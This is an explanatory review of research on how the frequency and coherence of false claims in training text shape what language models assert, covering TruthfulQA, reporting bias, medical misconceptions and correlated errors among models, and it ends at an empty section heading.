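Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the errors were scattered, varying unpredictably from problem to problem. A solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another version, the errors were coherent, so all incorrect solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

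Researchers often measure a model's preference by comparing the correct solution with one incorrect solution. Pair accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the correct solution the higher score. When errors are spread across many different incorrect solutions, this measure makes models look more truthful than they are. Suppose a problem has ten possible incorrect solutions, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each incorrect one 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any incorrect one, so pair accuracy is 100%, although the model has only matched the frequencies in its training text.

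Krestnikov corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the problems could have made, which was 12 per problem on average:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. Frequency matching gives the same share however many errors are possible, so a higher share means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency explains.

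| Model size (parameters) | Pair accuracy, scattered errors | Summed share, scattered errors | Summed share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

The last column includes only problems whose two solutions are equally long, because shorter solutions tend to be more probable whether or not they are correct.

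The largest of these models assigned the correct solution 59% of the probability against scattered errors, a much smaller advantage than its pair accuracy of 87% suggests. Against a coherent error, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size.

Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, and all of it counts against the correct answer, so the low shares in the smaller models don't show that they favored errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on similar problems with no errors, the correct answer's share was only 64%, compared with 99.7% in an 86-million-parameter model. On a second set of problems, where correct and incorrect solutions did not come in pairs, the correct answer's share was 58% to 59% in all but the smallest model.

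Krestnikov withdrew the claim, made in the first version of the paper, that models reject false systems that take more information to describe. The claim relied on pair accuracy, which was misleading. In one experiment, pair accuracy was 47% when a model was trained on a single false rule for each type of problem, and 79% when each error instead followed one of two false rules, chosen at random. But the summed share was almost the same, 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, because the two rules had divided the same probability between them.

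### Errors that a model can predict

A model can learn a coherent rule and apply it to new problems, but it can't predict scattered errors. To test whether this matters, Krestnikov made the choice of error depend on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern models can learn. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was then 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were unpredictable. With a single coherent rule, it was again close to 50%.

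The fall below 50% is hard to interpret. The correct answer was still more probable than the specific error that fit the pattern, so the fall may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. Coherence alone also doesn't guarantee that an error will keep the full share its frequency predicts. One coherent rule added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the later steps correct, and the correct answer's share against it was 56% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

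The result for coherent errors also held on ordinary text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing each name with a single substitute throughout, such as "Japan" for "France". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text favoured the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs. Scattered replacements were too varied to measure properly, because even one name had about 2,800 possible substitutes.

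The advantage over scattered errors may therefore be specific to mathematics. Correct solutions follow rules, so learning to solve one problem helps a model solve others, whereas learning one person's birthday doesn't help it predict another's. The evidence also comes from a single author and from models with at most about three billion parameters, and many of the results come from only two training runs.

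### When errors outnumber correct answers

As coherent errors become more common, models increasingly favour them. Krestnikov found that a 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when that answer made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. These percentages show how often the model favoured the false answer, not the probability it gave that answer. A model that gave the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem would favour it in every pair, so 72% means that the model did not always favour the more common answer.

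Outnumbering correct solutions gives errors less of an advantage when the errors differ from one another. The next table shows results for the 86-million-parameter model as the number of different errors per correct solution rises.

| Errors per correct solution | Share predicted by frequency matching | Measured share | Measured share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 57% |
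| 2 | 33% | 45% | 41% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% | 31% |

With four errors per correct solution, the correct answer received 36% of the probability, well above the predicted 20%. About eight possible errors shared the other 64%, averaging 8% each. The correct answer could therefore be the most probable one even though the errors together received most of the probability.

Whether a false claim wins depends less on how many documents are wrong than on whether they make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 documents answer a question, 20 of them correctly, and that a model matches their frequencies exactly. Its chance of answering correctly depends on how the other 80 documents divide and on the decoding method:

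| What the 80 incorrect documents contain | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 different errors, in two documents each | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| One error in 30 documents, and 50 others in one each | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| The same error in all 80 | 20% | 6% | 0% |

In the second row, fewer than a third of the documents contain the shared error, but greedy decoding always produces it because no other answer is as common. A true claim can also win without a majority, as in the first row, where most documents are wrong.

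In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the case in which each writer makes different mistakes. They simulated writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and were wrong about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writers' text. With 100 writers, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer.

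An earlier paper, *Transcendence* (2024), proves a similar result for a single unreliable source. If the source gives the correct answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,000 possible answers, the correct answer has a probability of about 10.1% and each wrong answer 0.09%. A low enough temperature removes nearly all the errors. However, the proof requires the errors to be random, which real mistakes often are not.

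*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes how shared mistakes arise in data collected from scientific papers. Many papers may use a unit that readers misinterpret in the same way, or researchers may copy a wrong value from one paper to the next. Correct values from independent sources can outnumber a random error, but a repeated error can become the majority. When that happens, statistics alone can't identify the true value, so someone has to check the reported values against physical laws or trace where they came from.

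Models can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues simulated writers who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but were more likely to write about those. When there were enough writers and they kept closely to the facts they knew, the model was far more accurate than any of them. Most writers would have got a given answer wrong, but the correct answer was common in the training text because the people who wrote about it were the ones who knew it.

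### Where competing answers meet inside a model

The less frequent answer can remain in the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four existing models further on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had a second biography that named a different university or employer. For comparison, the researchers also trained matching models without the second biographies.

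A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give after each one. Two versions of GPT-2 XL, trained with and without conflicting biographies, grew more certain from layer to layer at the same rate until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the version without conflicts kept growing more certain, while the other became less certain as it gave more probability to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern.

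The researchers then copied the activity of one attention layer from the conflict-free model into the other. At best, this switched 21% of GPT-2 XL's answers to the competing one. When they used real subjects from Marjanović and colleagues' questions, copying the same layer switched only 9%. Pham and colleagues found no component that settled conflicts in general, and suggest that different parts of the network may store the competing answers. The experiments used small models and deliberately contradictory text, so it isn't clear how often large models keep both sides of a real disagreement.

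### Formal writing and agreement with other documents

A claim's influence may also depend on who seems to be making it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets gave different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. They then measured how often the model gave each style's version the higher probability.

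The model favoured the version in newspaper style over the one in the style of a novel 64% of the time, and over social media posts 61% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 60% of the time. Newspapers and scientific reports did equally well. Newspapers beat novels on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. The preference remained when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring text that resembled the test.

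Li and colleagues suggest that models favour formal text because it tends to agree with other text. To test this, they credited biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people described, they added more biographies that agreed with the first group than with the second. The model then favoured the first group's claims about other people too, even though no extra biographies supported those claims. When the two groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference.

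They also changed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. When the two styles agreed with other biographies equally often, the preference vanished. When novels had nine times as much support as newspapers, the model favoured novels. This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create such preferences, at least during fine-tuning. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes a similar effect, in which a model learned more from new statements if they carried a label that had marked reliable statements earlier in training.

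So the frequency of other claims can make a model more likely to assert a given claim. If a newspaper usually agrees with the rest of the training text, a model may give more weight to something that only the newspaper reports. The experiments don't show how much this matters relative to the number of documents, because the competing claims always appeared in equal numbers of biographies. The researchers also used invented people and a model from 2023, and didn't test whether the same thing happens during pretraining.

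### Unreliable documents

If false statements tend to appear together, a model can also use the earlier statements in a document to predict whether later ones will be true. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested this with a small model trained on equations from simulated writers of varying reliability. When the training text contained a group of mostly truthful writers, the model gave correct answers a higher probability after text from a more reliable writer.

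*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as true or false. About 2.1% of the labels were "false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence about misinformation, though, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled false.

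The paper's toy model shows how a network could use such clustering. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. In the main experiment, 99% of the pairs were true. The model memorised the usual answers within about 1,000 batches of training text, but took about 7,500 to learn to recognise a false first statement. After that, when the first statement was false, it assigned a lower probability to the usual answer in the second.

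Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly when the researchers gave it sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer in the test sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This shows that the model used earlier statements to predict later ones. Showing that a model learns less from an unreliable document during training would require a different experiment.

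In the toy model, a statement counts as true if it gives the most frequent answer. Li and colleagues' model likewise learned to favour sources that agreed with most of the other text. These mechanisms could help a model ignore an unusual falsehood in an otherwise unreliable document. But if most documents repeat a misconception, the same mechanisms could lead a model to discount the accurate ones.

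### Questions with two documented answers

Researchers can't control the training text of a commercial model, but they can test how it answers questions on which real sources disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions that each have at least two documented answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others give 27 August.

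To find these disagreements, the researchers searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. A language model picked out pairs of documents that gave different values for the same fact, and another wrote questions about them. The researchers then used an automated web search to look for independent sources for each answer, and human reviewers checked the results. The final questions cover 402 separate disagreements, and many of them are about the same one in different words.

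The instructions told the models to give every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed. Another model graded the responses, and human graders agreed with its grades for 90% to 93% of the responses they checked.

| Model | All documented answers | Only some of them | None, or an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
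| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3 scored highest of the 32 models but left out a documented answer on almost half of the questions. Larger models fail completely on far fewer questions, but often because they have learned only one of the two answers. The share of incomplete responses more than tripled from the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest.

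Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents supported the more common and the less common answer to each question. They used a regression to estimate how the models' results changed with one count while the other stayed the same. The table gives the change in percentage points when the logarithm of a count rises by one standard deviation.

| Answer with more supporting documents | All answers | Only some | None or incorrect |
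|---|---|---|---|
| More common answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| Less common answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. Additional documents for the common answer mainly reduced the chance that a model would fail completely. A high total count is therefore not enough to predict that a model will give both answers, because most of the documents may support the same one.

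These counts come from a public web corpus and may not match the models' own training data. The regression also shows only a correlation. When both answers are common, writers may be more likely to explain why sources differ, and a model could learn that explanation as a single fact. Results for different kinds of disagreement fit this idea. On average, models gave complete answers to 18% of questions where sources simply reported different facts, but 39% of those where sources measured or estimated something differently. For example, 30 of the 32 models gave both usual estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 million and more than 100 million.

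The benchmark is less informative about which answer wins. A response with one answer gets the same grade whichever answer it gives, so the regression can't show that models chose the more common one. Individual questions suggest that they did. When asked about the price of the Freedom 251, no model gave both documented prices. Twenty-four models gave only one, and nearly all of these gave the widely reported figure of about $4 rather than the less common $7.

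Reasoning before answering helped some models recall both sides. It raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by only 0.7 to 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models did slightly worse with reasoning, by about seven and four questions, which is too little to show a real effect. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for Frederick Douglass without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 1818 and described that as the generally accepted year.

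## When the most repeated claim is false

Some of the disagreements in ElephantBench have no settled answer. A popular misconception, by contrast, is false, but it may still be the answer that most people write. When it is, frequency matching predicts that a model will usually assert it. The best-known test of this prediction dates from 2021.

### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested GPT-3 and three other families of models on them. The largest GPT-3 model did best, giving truthful answers to 58% of the questions when its prompt encouraged truthfulness. A person who could search the web truthfully answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions.

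Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, a pattern they call inverse scaling. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger models learning the training text better, including its falsehoods.

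An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful, as did the smallest model's answer about the mirror. The table shows GPT-3's results with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.4% |
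| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.6% |

As GPT-3 models got larger, the share of their answers that were true but uninformative fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, which more than accounts for the drop in truthfulness. About a fifth of the informative answers were true at every size. The larger models therefore gave more false answers mainly because they gave fewer uninformative ones. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where uninformative answers weren't an option. The largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 12% lower on it than the smallest.

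Inverse scaling did not hold for some models released soon afterwards. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that the largest models from Anthropic, the InstructGPT series and the Gopher series improved with size on the multiple-choice questions. Anthropic had trained its model to answer as if it always had a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, Anthropic's models became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. Whether a model repeats a misconception therefore can't depend only on how often the misconception appears in the pretraining text.

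### What the controls show

Lin and colleagues designed their questions to elicit imitative falsehoods, but they did not search any training text to see which false answers were common. They wrote questions, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them.

Discarding the questions that a model gets right lowers its score, whatever causes its errors. On the filtered questions, average truth scores fell from about 0.29 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.14 for the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also fell on the unfiltered questions, from 0.38 to 0.28, so filtering explains only part of the decline.

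The researchers also checked whether the models were failing because of the questions' wording. When they changed one to three words to make each question ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. When they paraphrased the original questions, scores barely changed. GPT-Neo/J also showed inverse scaling, although the researchers had not used it to filter the questions.

These checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but they don't show that the false answers were common in the training text. A model can also produce a falsehood by guessing or by drawing on a related fact, and some of the published answers look more like that. GPT-J answered that people use about 20% of their brains, but the popular myth is 10%. It also listed two Beatles albums as illegal in the United States, which is not a widespread belief. GPT-3 answered that all artificial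 intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. Many documents describe those laws, but few claim that real machines obey them.

A direct test would count how many documents in a training corpus give the true answer to each question and how many give the false one. Nobody appears to have published such a count for TruthfulQA.

### Documents for and against a misconception

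The closest substitute is a count for medical claims. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) chose 12 disputed or debunked claims and searched three open corpora for documents that mention both terms in each claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim, they took up to 100 documents with the two terms within 200 characters of each other, and used GPT-4o to classify each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The table gives their estimates from Dolma for eight of the claims.

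| Claim | Share in support, among documents that take a side | Estimated number in support |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirants cause breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 |
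| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

Only the first three claims had majority support, and the samples were small enough that the true figure for Gerson therapy could easily be below half. For the other nine claims, most of the documents that took a side opposed the claim. A famous misconception may therefore not be the most repeated claim on its subject, because many people write about it to correct it. The claim about vaccines and autism had by far the most supporting documents, but by the same estimates about 100,000 documents opposed it.

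Jia and colleagues then questioned four general-purpose models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. When they asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, such as how chelation therapy treats cancer, only 54% denied it and 31% supported it. The training text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the context. People who write about how a therapy works probably believe it works more often than people who write about the evidence for it. A model that has learned this will answer the two questions differently, so its answers are assertions rather than beliefs.

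To see whether the documents predicted the answers, the researchers scored each answer from 0 for a denial to 2 for support. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the share of documents supporting the claim and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, a correlation must be about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither result is significant. The share still looks like the better predictor. None of the three models with known training data denied the claims about magnet therapy or fluoride, which had the highest shares of support.

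### Misconceptions in newer models

TruthfulQA has become less useful for testing current models. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of its reference answers are wrong or out of date, and its questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. Wording can also give away the right answer in tests of this kind. The correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, such as "ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand", so a model could score well by preferring answers that contain "not". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes how to prevent this by writing false answers that also contain negations.

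Studies with other questions have had mixed results on whether models are worse than people. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) used myths from a book on popular psychology, such as the claim that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained, and found that people believed them more than the models did.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite result for 28 statements about autism. On average, people endorsed significantly fewer myths than the models, and Gemini had the highest error rate, at 48.7%. The models did better than people on myths that scientists have often debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on claims about autistic people's feelings and abilities. For example, only 15.2% of the people agreed that autistic people have no empathy.

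This pattern would make sense if models learn to reject a myth mainly from documents that correct it, but the researchers did not count any documents. Their participants may also have been unusually well informed, since about a fifth had a close relationship with an autistic person. There are few results on misconceptions in general for the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear how many popular myths they still repeat.

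### What is true and what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) studied how a model's handling of misconceptions changes during pretraining. The researchers tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of models with public training data. Each prompt began with obviously true or false statements, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, each followed by its correct label. The prompt then asked about a statement that was harder to judge. These harder statements included 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that has learned only what sounds true will get both kinds wrong.

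Accuracy swung between high and low from one checkpoint to another, even after trillions of tokens of training. The researchers found the same swings in other tests where a shallow pattern pointed to the wrong answer. In one, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on until the last, which broke the sequence. On that test, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens.

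The model's accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable over the same period. One more training step hardly changed the results, so the swings were not momentary noise. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Claim frequency alone can't explain this, because the training documents were in random order and each long stretch of training contained true and false claims in about the same proportions. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for the model's limited capacity, and that the particular documents in each stretch can determine which prevail. They tested this on the arithmetic task and could make the model settle into either behaviour by selecting the documents for further pretraining.

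The truth test may partly measure whether a model repeats the previous label. In some of the published examples, false statements come before a surprising truth and true statements before a misconception, so a model could fail by repeating the last label, which the researchers found models doing in other tests. A statement can also sound true without being common. Probably few people write that frogs are reptiles, but the claim resembles many true sentences about animals. The study therefore shows that a model's grasp of surprising facts can be unstable, but not that the model alternates between the truth and the most frequent claim.

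### Reporting bias

Training text can give a false picture of the world even if every statement in it is true, because people often leave out what everyone knows and write about what is unusual. Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is written about and how often it happens or is true. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme described the problem this poses for systems that learn about the world from text.

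Google's collection of digitised books contains "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's usual colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested whether language models misjudge the usual colours of objects as a result. For 521 objects, they gave models sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 colours. They then compared the results with people's judgements and with counts of phrases in the books.

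Choosing the colour that most often appeared next to an object's name gave the right answer for 36% of objects. Small models did about as well, and one of them, RoBERTa, ranked green first for bananas. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models reached 63% and 65% after seeing five examples. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the most frequent colour gave the right answer 44% of the time, while the two large models were right more than 80% of the time.

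As PaLM grew, its rankings of colours moved towards people's judgements and slightly away from the phrase counts:

| Model | Correlation with phrase counts | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Frequency may still have influenced the larger models. The phrase "green banana" can appear without any claim that bananas are green. The count also misses sentences such as "Most bananas turn yellow as they ripen", which states their usual colour but contains neither "green banana" nor "yellow banana". A count of claims in any wording might well favour yellow. Liu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that larger models make better use of longer passages and of words such as "most". They also had to use phrase counts from books and Wikipedia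 instead of the models' own training data. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt counts of adjacent words as a predictor than to doubt claim frequency.

### Diseases and demographic groups

Reporting bias has more serious consequences in medicine. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared what a corpus contains, what models assert and what is true. For 89 diseases, they counted how often each disease's name appeared in the Pile within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. For each disease, they ranked the groups by the probability the models gave to sentences stating that patients with the disease are usually members of that group. For 15 of the diseases, they also had official US figures for comparison.

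They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official figures (τ near zero), whatever the size of the model. They usually matched the counts from the Pile better, especially for gender, but the match was still weak. The group that a model ranked first for a disease was often not the one that the Pile mentioned most with that disease. Indigenous people had the second-lowest count in the Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases, but the models ranked Hispanic people second-lowest for almost every disease. Larger models followed the Pile's gender counts less closely than smaller ones, and the match was no better for diseases that the Pile mentioned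 more often.

The comparison with reality is flawed because the official figures are rates within each group, while the test sentences describe who most of the patients are. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a group of 200 million people and 15% of a group of three million. The smaller group has the higher rate but only 450,000 patients, compared with 20 million in the larger one. A model that ranked the larger group first would be wrong by the study's measure, even though most of the patients belong to that group. The Pile counts also have errors, because the researchers had no practical way to exclude phrases such as "white blood cells".

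Later studies avoided the problem with rates by asking models to describe patients and comparing their demographics with those of real patients. In 2025, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reported that 901 of 1,000 heart failure patients described by GPT-4 were men, although men are only about half of real patients. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 conditions. GPT-4o did so in 11, by a smaller margin, but overrepresented women in the other four. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, also from 2025, found a similar excess of men in Chinese models. In the model with the largest excess, men made up 79% of the described patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42% in national data.

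Reasoning models still have this problem. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) covered 36,000 patient descriptions written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For all 18 conditions, the racial mix differed significantly from US statistics. o3-mini typically overstated Black patients' share of cases by 44%, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%. Both models usually underrepresented White patients.

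The developers of these models have not published their training data, so the studies can't show whether the models' errors match it. The number of mentions alone would not easily explain the results for race. In the Pile, White is the most frequently mentioned group for 87 of 89 diseases, yet the reasoning models gave White patients too few cases. Writers may mention a patient's race mainly when they think it is relevant to the disease, which would make the association stronger than the number of mentions suggests. Post-training may also have changed the models' answers. Low-temperature decoding could partly explain the excess of men.

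### Errors that models share

GPT-4 and the Chinese models came from different companies but made the same mistake about who has high blood pressure. If frequency affects what models assert, we should expect shared errors like this, because large web corpora tend to contain the same claims. Shared errors are more likely when the false claims in the corpora agree with each other, since conflicting ones would lead different models to different wrong answers.

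Suppose a test has 100 questions. For half of them, 80% of documents repeat the same misconception, and for the other half every document is right. Two models that match these frequencies and sample at a temperature of 1 will each get about 40 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 16 questions. But all the errors are in the same half, where each model is wrong 80% of the time, so they are both wrong on about 32. With greedy decoding, both would be wrong on the same 50.

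Real models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

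After accounting for other factors, the researchers found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. As models improve, they make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of those errors in common.

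Other tests also show models agreeing on wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models tested answered wrongly. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but models with the right answer were often outvoted.

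### How much agreement is worth

When people use several models to check a claim, they usually treat each one as a separate source of evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when errors are correlated. If each of N models is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share that are right is

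p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For independent models, ρ is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. The correlated group is therefore only as informative as a smaller group of independent models, with an effective size of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44 in the formula. With that ρ, even an unlimited number of models would provide only as much evidence as about 2.3 independent ones (1/0.44).

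Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

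where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity with a simple classifier. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, ρ also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why using more varied models makes so little difference. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate pair from one family can therefore be a better choice than a more varied pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also reports that errors were about as correlated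 between models from different providers as between models from the same provider.

Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. A consistency check can find some of these errors without the correct answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. For this group of claims, the check could prove that at least 11% were false. But it misses any misconception that both models assert consistently, because they accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

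A model can also repeat the same wrong answer when asked a question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question. In one set of results on difficult science questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Models from different providers also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance.

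Agreement among models can still be useful evidence, although it doesn't reveal errors they all share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science questions. The researchers examined all six and judged four to be real shared errors.

### Causes other than shared text

None of these studies of agreement counted documents, so they can't show how many shared errors come from the training text. Some of those errors may be correct answers marked wrong. If a test's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. Wrong keys would also make the most accurate models look the most alike, because they would account for a larger share of those models' apparent errors.

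Multiple-choice questions can also increase agreement. They often include a wrong option meant to be tempting, so random choice is a low baseline. People who had never read the same text might choose the same wrong option too. When models judge claims, a general tendency to answer "yes" also increases agreement. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency before calculating the figures above.

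Models can also be related without outsiders knowing. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Developers may start from the same base model or train one model on another's output. Either would pass on the earlier model's errors, however often those errors appeared in the original text.

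Models can also make the same mistake because they reason similarly. The four real shared errors in *LLMs as a Jury* each came from a common convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a reaction's energy per mole. Models may have learned these habits because they are frequent in scientific writing, but the wrong answer itself doesn't have to appear in any document.

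## Falsehoods repeated on purpose or labelled as false

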